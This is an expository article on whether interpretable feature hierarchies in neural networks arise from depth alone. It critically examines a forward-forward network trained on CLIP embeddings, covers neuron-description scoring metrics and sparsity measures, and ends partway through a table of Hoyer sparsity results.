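# Do Hierarchies of Interpretable Features in Neural Networks Come from Depth Alone?

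## What a feature hierarchy is and what could cause one

A feature hierarchy is an ordering, by layer, of the things that an artificial neural network responds to. In the standard account, given by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer of a network that classifies photographs detects edges at particular places and angles, the next detects small arrangements of edges, a third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect the objects. These features appear during training without an engineer specifying them, and researchers disagree about why. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, reported such an ordering and wrote that it "emerges from depth alone", depth being the number of layers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "hierarchy" and "alone"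 mean.

### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network of the plainest kind is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation. It takes the numbers that come out of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A very common choice of function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer *l*:

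h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here h_0 is the input (for example, pixel values), W_l contains the weights, and b_l contains the constants. Depth is the number of layers an input passes through, and width is the number of neurons in one layer.

The ReLU matters. Take it away and two layers compute W_2(W_1 x), which equals (W_2 W_1)x, and a single layer with weights W_2 W_1 could do that just as well. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, a review of how networks acquire their features, drew the moral that linear features cannot be stacked into more abstract ones. (Extra linear layers may still affect how training arrives at a given function. That is a separate matter.)

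Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The network processes an example, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the target. Backpropagation then works back through the layers from the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The targets are often labels supplied by people, which is called supervision, but labels are optional. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes an older method in which the first layer learns features that can reconstruct the input, the second learns features that can reconstruct the first layer's activity, and so on through the layers.

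A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activity, responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers use directions because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept that a person can describe.

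### How a neuron gets its meaning

To label a neuron, researchers run many inputs through the network, collect those that excite the neuron most, describe what these have in common, and score the description. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes a typical run in which 50,000 examples go through the model and the description is based on the top 20. A language model can write and score the descriptions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied GPT-4 to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and found just over 1,000 with descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

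The scoring step deserves some suspicion, because claims about abstraction usually rest on these descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example with six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The dogs and the cat activate the neuron, so the right description is "pet". Recall is the share of the activating pictures that a description fits. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

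| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only the pictures that strongly activate a neuron can measure only recall, and "animal" and "pet" score equally on recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of crowdsourced ratings. Over-general descriptions are among the worst errors to miss when studying hierarchy, because they make a neuron look more abstract than it is. If neurons in late layers merely respond to more varied pictures, any description that covers all of the top 20 will be vague, and raters will still accept it. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics, and only five, including IoU and correlation, passed two simple checks for descriptions that are too narrow or too broad.

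A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test for language-model features in which a scoring model reads a description and a passage with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit. The software that prepared the test tended to put more marks on passages where the feature was inactive. Given the number of marks on inactive passages, a rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the description reached 0.838. Chen did not show that published rankings of features are wrong, and on passages without such cues, one scorer did far better with the real description than with a shuffled one (a correlation of 0.331 against 0.013). The level of a score is therefore weak evidence by itself, but a difference between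 two layers scored in the same way may be more informative.

### Three senses of hierarchy

Take a photograph of a golden retriever on a lake shore.

An early neuron may respond to one edge of the dog's ear at one spot in the frame. Move the dog a little and the neuron falls silent. A later neuron may respond to the dog's head wherever it is and whichever way it faces. This is hierarchy as abstraction across layers, with abstraction meaning independence from the details of particular inputs. (A neuron that responded equally to every picture would be perfectly independent of detail and of no interest, so a sensible measure also has to check that the neuron still tells some things apart.)

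If a feature hierarchy is compositional, the neuron for a dog's head gets its input from neurons for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The evidence for this is in the weights between layers, because pictures that excite each neuron don't show how the neurons are connected.

A feature hierarchy can also be a taxonomy, where every picture that fits a narrower feature also fits a broader one. For example, a golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Tang and colleagues use a similar example, with neurons for "Golden Retriever", "various dogs" and "animal scenes". This definition doesn't depend on layers, so all of these features could be in the same layer.

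Writers easily conflate composition, in which later features are built from earlier ones, with abstraction, in which later features depend less on detail. *Deep Learning for AI*, for example, attributes the success of deep networks to features in one layer combining to make more abstract features in the next. In InceptionV1, however, composition does not always bring abstraction. One neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. This is composition by "and", which requires more features to be present than a wheel neuron does, and in a particular layout, so it is hard to see any gain in independence from detail. The same network has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, and after three layers it merges them into neurons that respond to both. This composition by "or" does increase independence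 from detail. Showing that later features are built from earlier ones therefore doesn't show that they are more abstract. Nor does greater abstraction show that a feature was assembled from its parts. As Olah and colleagues point out, the network could have come to respond to heads facing either way by detecting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, without assembling a head.

A network can separate general categories such as "animal" in earlier layers than specific ones such as "retriever", even though the general categories are more abstract. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) looked for clusters of images in the layers of ResNet152, a very deep image classifier. Layer 97 had two clusters, animals and objects, and clusters for the final classes emerged only around layer 140. The late layers may well be more abstract in another sense,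 if their responses depend less on pose and lighting.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a feature hierarchy began with research on cat vision. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) remarked that the patterns of light most effective at one level of the visual pathway may no longer be the most effective at the next. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" ones. A simple cell typically responded to a bar or edge of light only at the right angle and in the right place. A complex cell also needed the right angle, but the exact place didn't matter. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from a set of simple cells with the same preferred angle and staggered positions, so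 that an edge anywhere in the region excites some of them. They noted the oddity that the higher cells would be less selective than the cells feeding them. They also called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned the scheme into a working network, though he knew of evidence against its original form. His S-cells learned their features without labels, by seeing the same patterns repeatedly. His C-cells, whose input connections he fixed in advance, responded whenever at least one S-cell in their neighbourhood did. After training, each C-cell in the last layer responded to one pattern wherever it appeared. Depth alone can hardly explain this impressive result, because the tolerance to position came from the fixed connections, and a competitive learning rule, which strengthened only the strongest responders, kept the S-cells from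 duplicating one another's features.

### The argument from depth to abstraction

The classical case for expecting abstract features in deep networks is the one in the review by Bengio and colleagues. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. The concepts that are useful for describing the world form a hierarchy, with the more abstract ones defined in terms of less abstract ones.
2. An abstract concept survives most small changes to the input, so it depends on the raw input in a highly non-linear way.
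3. A deep network computes each layer's features from the previous layer's and can re-use them in many combinations. The number of paths through it can grow exponentially with depth, and for some families of functions a deep network is exponentially more compact than a shallow one.
4. So deep networks can form progressively more abstract features in their higher layers.

The argument supports its conclusion well, but the conclusion is only that a deep network can have a feature hierarchy. The first premise is about the world, so the argument already depends on the structure of the data. The third is about what a deep network can represent. None of the premises implies that training will produce such features or put them in the right order. Adding a layer makes a new transformation possible but does not force one. For example, activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a further ReLU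 layer that multiplies each of them by one and adds nothing passes them on unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues had some evidence for their argument, since stacking layers one at a time had often produced features with better invariance in experiments. They acknowledged that convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, complicate the argument because engineers build abstraction into them explicitly through pooling, which merges responses from neighbouring positions. Their review also lists hierarchy and sparsity as separate assumptions that a designer might build into a learning system, and neither implies the other.

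### The candidate causes, and what "alone" would take

At least six things could produce an ordering of features, and most trained networks contain several of them at once.

- Depth: a later layer works on the output of an earlier one, so more steps separate it from the raw input.
- Sparsity: if only a few neurons may be active on any input, each has a reason to specialise. A penalty in training can enforce this, or it can come about without one.
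- Supervision: labels mark some differences as relevant and the rest as ignorable. LeCun and colleagues note that in classification the higher layers amplify what matters for telling classes apart and suppress the rest.
- Structure of the data: if objects really consist of parts, and categories really nest, a network may simply pick this up. Where the input is the output of another network, its structure includes whatever that other network has learned.
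- Breadth of the data: a network that has processed nothing but dogs has little occasion to form a feature for animals in general. Breadth means variety, and a million more photographs of dogs would not add much of it.
- Architecture: pooling and restrictions on which neurons connect to which can impose an ordering before training begins.

A hierarchy comes "from depth alone" if the ordering appears when one adds layers while the other five causes are absent or held fixed. Examining a single trained network is not enough to show this, because even if its third layer is more abstract than its first, the two may also differ in width or in how much of the image reaches each neuron. A better test compares networks that differ, as far as possible, only in their number of layers.

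Removing the other causes also supports a different conclusion than holding them fixed does. If the ordering appears when the other causes are absent, depth is sufficient for it. If the ordering grows as layers are added while the other causes stay constant, depth contributes to it but might have no effect without them. Strict sufficiency is very hard to show, because data nearly always have some structure and a network trained on pure noise has little to learn.

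An ordering across layers needs more than one layer by definition, as does building later features from earlier ones, though a taxonomy needs only one. Whether any other cause is necessary is an empirical question, tested by removing that cause. If an ordering appears in a network that had no sparsity penalty, the penalty was not necessary in that setting. This does not show that depth produced the ordering, since the labels, the data and the architecture may all still have been in place. An untrained network with the same layers is a useful null model, a comparison system that lacks the cause under test. If it shows the same ordering, training did not create it, and if it shows none, layers without training were not enough.

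## A forward-forward network on CLIP embeddings and the depth-alone claim

Tang and colleagues looked for a hierarchy of features in a small three-layer network trained on the output of CLIP, an already trained network, rather than in an ordinary image classifier. They trained the small network with their own method, Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward (GCFF), and use it to interpret CLIP. Ideally, each of its neurons picks out one concept that CLIP has encoded. Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder for this, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned features. Tang and colleagues object that a sparse autoencoder can find only features that are directions in the layer's activity, and that it returns them in no order. They argue that brains get ordered features from learning rules that are local to each layer, so an artificial network with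 local rules might do the same.

### CLIP embeddings

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on images from the web and their captions. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training moves an image's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of other captions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

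Tang and colleagues used CLIP-ViT-L/14, whose image network has 24 layers and produces a final embedding of 768 numbers. An image has therefore already passed through 24 layers whose training involved language before it reaches "layer 1" of GCFF.

### How GCFF trains a layer

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains a network without backpropagation. Each layer processes real ("positive") and fake ("negative") examples, and training adjusts that layer's weights so that its neurons respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fake ones. Hinton calls the strength of this response "goodness". No layer receives any signal from the layers above it.

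The hard part is finding good negative examples. For handwritten digits, Hinton combined parts of two digits into an image that looks like a digit but isn't one. This method does not work well for photographs. *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (SCFF; Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an image paired with itself as a positive example and an image paired with a different image as a negative example, so it needs no labels. A pair can be treated as a single long input, with weights W_1 for the first image and W_2 for the second. Since the order of the images makes no difference, W_1 and W_2 converge to the same weights W, and W x + W x′ = W(x + x′). The network can therefore take the sum of the two images as its input.

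GCFF keeps the addition but changes the pairs. Every image has a coarse label y, such as "canine". For an image with embedding x_i, the method forms several pairs of each kind:

x_pos = x_i + x_j, where y_i = y_j and i ≠ j

x_neg = x_i + x_k, where y_i ≠ y_k

A positive pair might be a retriever and a poodle, and a negative pair a retriever and a truck.

Tang and colleagues also added routing. They divide the neurons of each layer equally among the coarse classes, and during training an image passes only through the neurons of its own class, in every layer. If a layer has M neurons and there are C classes, each class gets M/C of them. No connections run between the groups, so GCFF is really C separate three-layer networks standing side by side. Within one group, with x as the input:

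h_1 = ReLU(W_1 x), h_2 = ReLU(W_2 h_1), h_3 = ReLU(W_3 h_2)

(W_1 and W_2 here are the weights of successive layers.) The goodness G of a layer is the mean squared activation of the group's k neurons in that layer, where a_1 to a_k are their activations:

G = (a_1² + a_2² + … + a_k²) / k

Each layer then has its own loss, averaged over many pairs:

loss = −log σ(G_pos − θ_pos) − log σ(θ_neg − G_neg), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

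The researchers choose the constant thresholds θ_pos and θ_neg in advance. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the goodness of positive pairs is well above θ_pos and the goodness of negative pairs is well below θ_neg.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers and the canine group has two neurons. The retriever's embedding is (1.0, 0.2), the poodle's is (0.8, 0.4) and the truck's is (−0.6, 0.9). Neuron A has weights (1, 0), so it copies the first number. Neuron B has weights (1, −1), so it subtracts the second number from the first. θ_pos is 2 and θ_neg is 1.

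| Pair | Sum of embeddings | Neuron A | Neuron B | Goodness | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| retriever + poodle (positive) | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.34 | 0.54 |
| retriever + truck (negative) | (0.4, 1.1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The goodness of the positive pair is (1.8² + 1.2²)/2 = 2.34, which contributes −log σ(0.34) = 0.54. For the negative pair, ReLU turns neuron B's total of −0.7 into zero, so the goodness is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 and the contribution is −log σ(0.92) = 0.34. The layer's loss on these pairs is about 0.87, and training would adjust the weights to lower it.

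The loss depends on the average squared activation over the neurons, not on which neurons respond. Activations of 1.4 and 0.2 give the same goodness as activations of 1 and 1. A layer with one neuron for retrievers and another for poodles can therefore do as well as a layer with two neurons for dogs in general. All three layers have the same kind of loss and the same labels, so nothing in the loss favours concrete features in layer 1 or abstract ones in layer 3. This supports Tang and colleagues' claim that they prescribed no levels, but it doesn't explain why any ordering should appear.

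A second layer could even lower the loss without forming any new feature. Suppose each neuron in layer 2 doubles the activation of one neuron in layer 1. Goodness quadruples, to 9.36 for the positive pair and 0.32 for the negative pair, and with the same thresholds the loss falls from 0.87 to 0.41. Yet each neuron in layer 2 would respond most strongly to exactly the same images as the layer 1 neuron it copies. *HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) describes the standard remedy of rescaling a layer's output before passing it to the next layer. Hinton's version would turn (1.8, 1.2) into (1.18, 0.78) and (0.4, 0) into (1.41, 0). Both now have a goodness of 1, so layer 2 can distinguish them only by their pattern. GCFF's published equations contain no such step. (The code may well have one, since SCFF, on which GCFF builds, adjusts the activity between layers.) If the equations are complete, GCFF's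 training puts less pressure on deeper layers to form new features than Hinton's original does.

In the example, the truck reaches the canine group as half of the negative pair and silences neuron B. This is in tension with Tang and colleagues' account of routing, in which the neurons in a group "never encounter samples from other categories" and so have to find distinctions within their own category, such as breeds of dog. (The paper does not say where a pair with two different labels goes; presumably the label of the first image decides.) If negative pairs never reached the group, the second half of the loss would have no effect, and training could keep lowering the first half simply by making the weights larger. For this group, positive and negative pairs differ in whether the second image is a canine, so the loss trains the group on the boundary between canines and everything else. It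 does not directly train the neurons to tell a retriever from a poodle, although neurons that start with different random weights may end up doing so anyway.

### Scores and accuracies

Tang and colleagues trained a separate three-layer module on each of two image collections. For STL-10, they used the ten existing classes, such as birds, ships and trucks, as the coarse labels. They grouped the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K into about 300 coarse ones.

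To find out what a neuron responds to, they ranked the evaluation images by the neuron's activation and took the top 20. In each layer, they kept the 20 neurons whose top images had the highest average cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings. The language model GPT-5.4-mini captioned each image, covering its objects, central focus, colour and scene, and then wrote one sentence about what each neuron's 20 images had in common. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash then compared that sentence with each caption and marked the shared feature it described as present or absent. The alignment score is the proportion of "present" marks.

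Across 430 neurons (8,600 images), the mean alignment score was 0.829 with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and 0.824 with Gemini-3-Flash. Both are well above 0.5, the threshold for a meaningful feature in an earlier study of the human brain. The two judges agreed on 91.0% of the marks, but two judges who each say "present" about 83% of the time would agree on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, was 0.687, or roughly (0.91 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71). This is respectable, but both judges worked from the same captions, so their agreement is not evidence that the captions were right.

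A description that is too general can still get a high score of this kind. Oikarinen and colleagues add that researchers should not test a description on the same data they used to write it, but GCFF's descriptions were written and tested on the same 20 images. The scores do support the modest conclusion that a selected neuron's top images have something describable in common.

It is unclear how Tang and colleagues arrived at 430 neurons. Three layers on two datasets, at 20 neurons per layer, make 120. Extra runs or counting each class's group separately would not explain the total either, because 430 is not a multiple of 20. They must have used some further rule to choose which neurons to include, but they do not state it.

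They also trained GCFF networks from scratch, without CLIP, to classify images from STL-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The table gives accuracies in percent, with results from two other forward-forward papers for comparison.

| Method | Source of the figures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Tang and colleagues | 98.8 | 87.9 | 91.7 | 65.9 |
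| GCFF | Tang and colleagues | 98.4 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 49.9 |
| SCFF | Tang and colleagues | 98.2 | 74.9 | 66.7 | 48.7 |
| SCFF | Chen and colleagues | 98.7 | 80.8 | 77.3 | – |
| HCL-FF | Yao and colleagues | 99.7 | 91.7 | – | 70.1 |

GCFF is nearly as accurate as backpropagation on digits but far less accurate on photographs, trailing by 23 percentage points on STL-10. Other forward-forward algorithms have higher reported accuracies, although Tang and colleagues call GCFF the state of the art among them. Chen and colleagues reported higher accuracies for SCFF on all three datasets used to test both algorithms, and HCL-FF, which came out two months before GCFF, is about 16 points better on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Differences in the size and design of the networks may explain much of these gaps. GCFF's lower accuracy doesn't count against the hierarchy, since a mediocre classifier could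 still have well-ordered features.

### The evidence for an ordering

Tang and colleagues' evidence for the ordering itself comes from inspecting images. They describe a layer-1 neuron that responds to a specific object (eggnog), a layer-2 neuron that responds to a group of objects with a shared function, linking or fastening (chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks), and a layer-3 neuron that responds to a property of the environment (water in the background, whatever is in front of it). An appendix has more examples from each layer for both datasets.

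The claim has to be about abstraction across layers, because these examples neither form a taxonomy nor give evidence of composition. Eggnog is not a kind of fastener, and an eggnog detector would not be a useful part of a padlock detector.

Depth has a decent claim to the credit if the ordering is real. The three layers share their labels, their training images and the form of their loss, and Tang and colleagues told none of them how abstract to be. A systematic difference between the layers would then most likely come from their positions in the stack. (Their widths could differ as well, and the paper does not give them.)

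There is also a plausible mechanism. Tang and colleagues stress that GCFF's neurons are nonlinear functions of the embedding and can therefore capture concepts that no single direction expresses. This helps mainly in layers 2 and 3, because a neuron in layer 1 computes a weighted sum and cuts it off at zero, so it still follows a single direction. Let z be an image's position along some direction of the embedding, and suppose that two neurons in layer 1 compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). A neuron in layer 2 that adds them computes the absolute value of z, so it responds to images at either end and ignores those in the middle. In the same way, a neuron in layer 2 could respond to both padlocks and necklaces even if CLIP puts them far apart. This is composition by "or", which does increase independence from detail. One could check whether GCFF's neurons work like this by examining the weights between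 the layers, but Tang and colleagues report no such check.

No reply to the paper seems to have been published yet. Objections to it therefore have to be based on its design and on other researchers' findings about CLIP and forward-forward training.

### Labels and routing

The coarse labels in GCFF determine which images make a positive pair, which make a negative pair, and which neurons process them. In effect, they define what the neurons in each group should treat as shared, although no label marks a feature as concrete or abstract.

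The layer-3 neuron for water may be a fairly direct product of the label "ship", one of STL-10's ten classes. Most photographs of ships have water in them, and most photographs of cats and trucks do not, so in the ship group a neuron that responds to water would raise the goodness of positive pairs and leave that of negative pairs low. Tang and colleagues do not say which class's group their water neuron belongs to, but the training procedure gives no reason to rule out the ship group.

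The examples from the first two layers raise a similar doubt. Eggnog is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and so are chain, knot, padlock, necklace and hook. If the 300 coarse classes group several of those objects together, the layer-2 neuron may have recovered the category used to select its training pairs. The paper doesn't list the coarse classes, so readers can't check this.

Routing also complicates the statement that GCFF has no sparsity constraint. With ten classes, at least 90% of the neurons in a layer are out of action for any training image. With 300 classes the figure is above 99%. It is true that there is no penalty on activity, and within a group all the neurons may respond at once. But a rule that switches off nine neurons in ten is surely a constraint on how many can be active, and it pushes neurons to specialise by class, much as one would expect of enforced sparsity. (Forward-forward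 training can also produce sparse activity with no such rule, as Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, found.)

### What CLIP may already contain

GCFF takes its input from CLIP, a network that could already have formed its own hierarchy. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, looked for one in CLIP and similar models. They expected general concepts to be near the centre of the embedding space, because the embedding of "animal" has to be near those of dogs, zebras and fish. They used the embedding of an empty caption as the centre, since an empty caption would suit almost any picture, and measured how general a caption is by how close its embedding is to that centre.

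To test the idea, Alper and Averbuch-Elor built a collection of images with four captions each, running from general to specific. One set goes from "animal" to "goat" to "goat on island" to a full sentence about a goat eating leaves. On 1,000 such images that they had checked by hand, CLIP-type models without further training did better than earlier models designed specifically for hierarchies. They conclude that the hierarchy emerged in CLIP, which was trained only to match images with text.

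If an embedding already encodes how general a concept is, GCFF's layers may be recovering an order that CLIP created. Two studies support this possibility by using sparse autoencoders to find features in CLIP without a stack of extra layers. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) extracted more than 120 concepts with a sparse autoencoder that learns at several levels of detail at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found both general and specific features in the final embeddings of CLIP-ViT-L/14, the model that GCFF uses.

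Grandien and colleagues found a feature that covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look nothing like each other, and the researchers attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, in which the word "pool" occurs with all of them. GCFF's neuron for chains, padlocks and necklaces, fasteners that share a function but not an appearance, could have a similar origin, since people describe such objects in similar words. Language can evidently determine which things are grouped together, but it is probably not the full explanation, because the main trends in their study were much the same with DINOv2, an image network trained without captions.

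These points weaken the claim that depth alone creates the hierarchy more than the claim that the layers are ordered. GCFF's three layers might still sort CLIP's concepts from specific to general, which would be worth knowing, but it would not show that depth can produce the concepts, or their generality, from raw images. Tang and colleagues could have looked into this, because they also trained GCFF networks on images from scratch, but they report only those networks' accuracies.

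### Selection, and judgement by eye

Tang and colleagues scored only the neurons in each layer whose top images were most similar to one another, so the mean score of 0.83 describes the best neurons, and the typical neuron may be much harder to interpret. They measured similarity with CLIP, which is also the network under study. If CLIP places billiard tables and swimming pools close together, a neuron that responds to both will pass this selection step.

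Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used a similar measure with more safeguards. For each neuron, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of images in a large set, giving more weight to images that activated the neuron strongly. In their main results, they took the similarities from DINOv2 instead of CLIP. They also asked people which of two neurons had top images that were more focused on one thing. People's choices matched the measure in 79.0% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 93.5% for pairs of neurons with very different scores and 55.7%, close to chance, for pairs with nearly equal scores.

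The level of the scores depended heavily on which model was used to measure image similarity. CLIP's original neurons, most of which respond to several unrelated things, averaged about 0.01 with DINOv2 and about 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. A similarity of 0.5 between CLIP embeddings may therefore mean very little, and judging a neuron's top 20 images requires knowing how similar 20 random images are.

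The screen also works in GCFF's favour in another way. Grandien and colleagues treat high similarity between a feature's images as a sign that the feature is specific, and low similarity as a sign that it is abstract. This is reasonable, because pictures of eggnog resemble each other more than pictures with water somewhere in the background do. Screening for similar images therefore favours the most specific neurons in every layer. If abstract neurons in layer 3 still passed the screen, the layer as a whole could be more abstract than the selected examples suggest.

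It also means that Tang and colleagues had a rough measure of abstraction. They calculated the similarity for every neuron, and if abstraction increases with depth, the average should fall from layer 1 to layer 3. They don't report these averages. They also don't report alignment scores by layer, which would help distinguish abstract neurons from neurons that respond to unrelated images, since both kinds have dissimilar top images. They could have measured abstraction more directly with another method from Pach and colleagues, who used photographs of animals and plants to locate each neuron in the tree of species. Pach and colleagues took pairs of the neuron's top images, found the smallest group in the tree that contains both species, and averaged how far down the tree those groups lie. ImageNet's classes also belong to a tree, so the same calculation would be possible for GCFF.

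Without a measure, the ordering depends on how a reader sees a few sets of pictures. Water is not obviously more abstract than eggnog. A neuron that responded to rippling blue would also ignore the foreground, and most people would call it a texture detector, which the standard account would place in early layers. Someone who expects layer 3 to be abstract will tend to describe its neurons in abstract terms. To avoid this bias, people could rate a shuffled mix of neurons from all the layers without knowing which layer each came from, but Tang and colleagues do not mention doing so.

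They also report no comparison with an untrained module, a shallower one, or one trained on shuffled labels. The alignment scores can't replace these comparisons, since untrained networks sometimes score well too. An untrained module would be especially informative because even random weights would pass on some of the structure in CLIP's embeddings.

### Depth in other forward-forward networks

The evidence is mixed on whether forward-forward networks generally develop a hierarchy, as one might expect if local training and depth were enough. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as they added layers to SCFF, although their final classifier used the outputs of all the layers so far, so each new layer also gave it more input. In a four-layer network for STL-10, they also saw the highest layers concentrate on the outlines of objects and the main contents of the image. *Adaptive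 Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025), however, describes forward-forward networks for images whose accuracy tends to fall with depth, and interprets this as a weakening capacity for abstraction in the deeper layers. Accuracy is at best an indirect sign of abstraction, but a hierarchy that helped with classification should raise it.

Yao and colleagues go further and attribute the problem to local training itself. They argue that networks trained with backpropagation progress naturally from simple cues to meaningful categories, whereas forward-forward training makes every layer, including the first, attempt the full classification on its own. Tang and colleagues expect nearly the opposite from local rules. In two earlier forward-forward networks that Yao and colleagues examined, accuracy stopped improving well before the last layer.

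HCL-FF solves this by building the hierarchy into the labels. In its 17-layer network, the early layers are trained to distinguish broad groups of classes, later layers narrower groups, and the last layer the individual classes. This raised accuracy from 54.65% to 61.61% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but lowered it slightly, from 88.80% to 88.20%, on CIFAR-10, which has ten. The trained network showed the intended order from broad to fine distinctions. GCFF reports the opposite order, with specific concepts such as eggnog in the shallow layers and broad ones such as scenery in the deep layers. Forward-forward training evidently allows more than one order, and in HCL-FF the labels determined it.

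## Sparse activity without a sparsity penalty

Tang and colleagues train GCFF "without any sparsity constraint" and do not report how sparse its layers are. Activation sparsity, meaning that few neurons are active on any given input, can arise without a penalty that enforces it. If GCFF's layers are sparse, sparsity may explain some of what Tang and colleagues attribute to depth.

The link between sparsity and selective neurons is partly arithmetic. If 5% of a layer's neurons are active on the average image, then the average neuron is active on 5% of the images. A neuron that responds to 5% of images is more likely to respond to a single kind of thing than one that responds to half of them, though the images it responds to could still have nothing in common.

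### The Hoyer measure

Counting the silent neurons treats a barely active neuron the same as a very active one. A measure that Patrik Hoyer proposed in 2004 avoids this. For a layer of n neurons with activations a_1 to a_n, none of them negative:

S = (√n − R) / (√n − 1), where R = (a_1 + … + a_n) / √(a_1² + … + a_n²)

If k of the n neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, R is √k, so S is 1 when only one neuron is active and 0 when all are. With 1,000 neurons, S is (31.6 − 5)/(31.6 − 1), or about 0.87, when 25 are equally active, 0.71 when 100 are, and 0.52 when 250 are.

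An untrained layer is a useful null model. With random weights, about half of the inputs to ReLU are negative and the others vary in size. If the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero, S is about 0.45 for 1,000 neurons. Training is therefore not needed to explain values of S near 0.45.

Goodness does not depend on S. Activations of 1.4 and 0.2 have the same goodness as 1 and 1, but S is 0.68 for the first pair and 0 for the second. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) makes the same point and treats this independence as a defect. So if forward-forward networks become sparse, the cause is not a sparsity term in the objective.

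### One network, three kinds of training

They do become sparse. In *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, Tosato and colleagues trained networks with three fully connected ReLU layers on four collections of small images: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothes and shoes), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Each layer had 1,000 neurons for the first two collections and 3,072 for the others. They used three kinds of training:

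- Forward-forward. Ten pixels in the corner of each image encode a class label, with one pixel lit. An image with its correct label is a positive example, and an image with a wrong label is a negative one. Each layer learns separately.
- Backpropagation on goodness. The examples are the same, but backpropagation adjusts all the layers together to improve the network's overall goodness.
- Backpropagation on cross-entropy. This is ordinary classification, in which the loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class. The images carry no label pixels.

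They then measured S on test images that each network had classified correctly, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Training | Layer | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-forward | 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| | 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Backpropagation on goodness | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| | 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
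| | 3 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Backpropagation on cross-entropy | 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | 2 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| | 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

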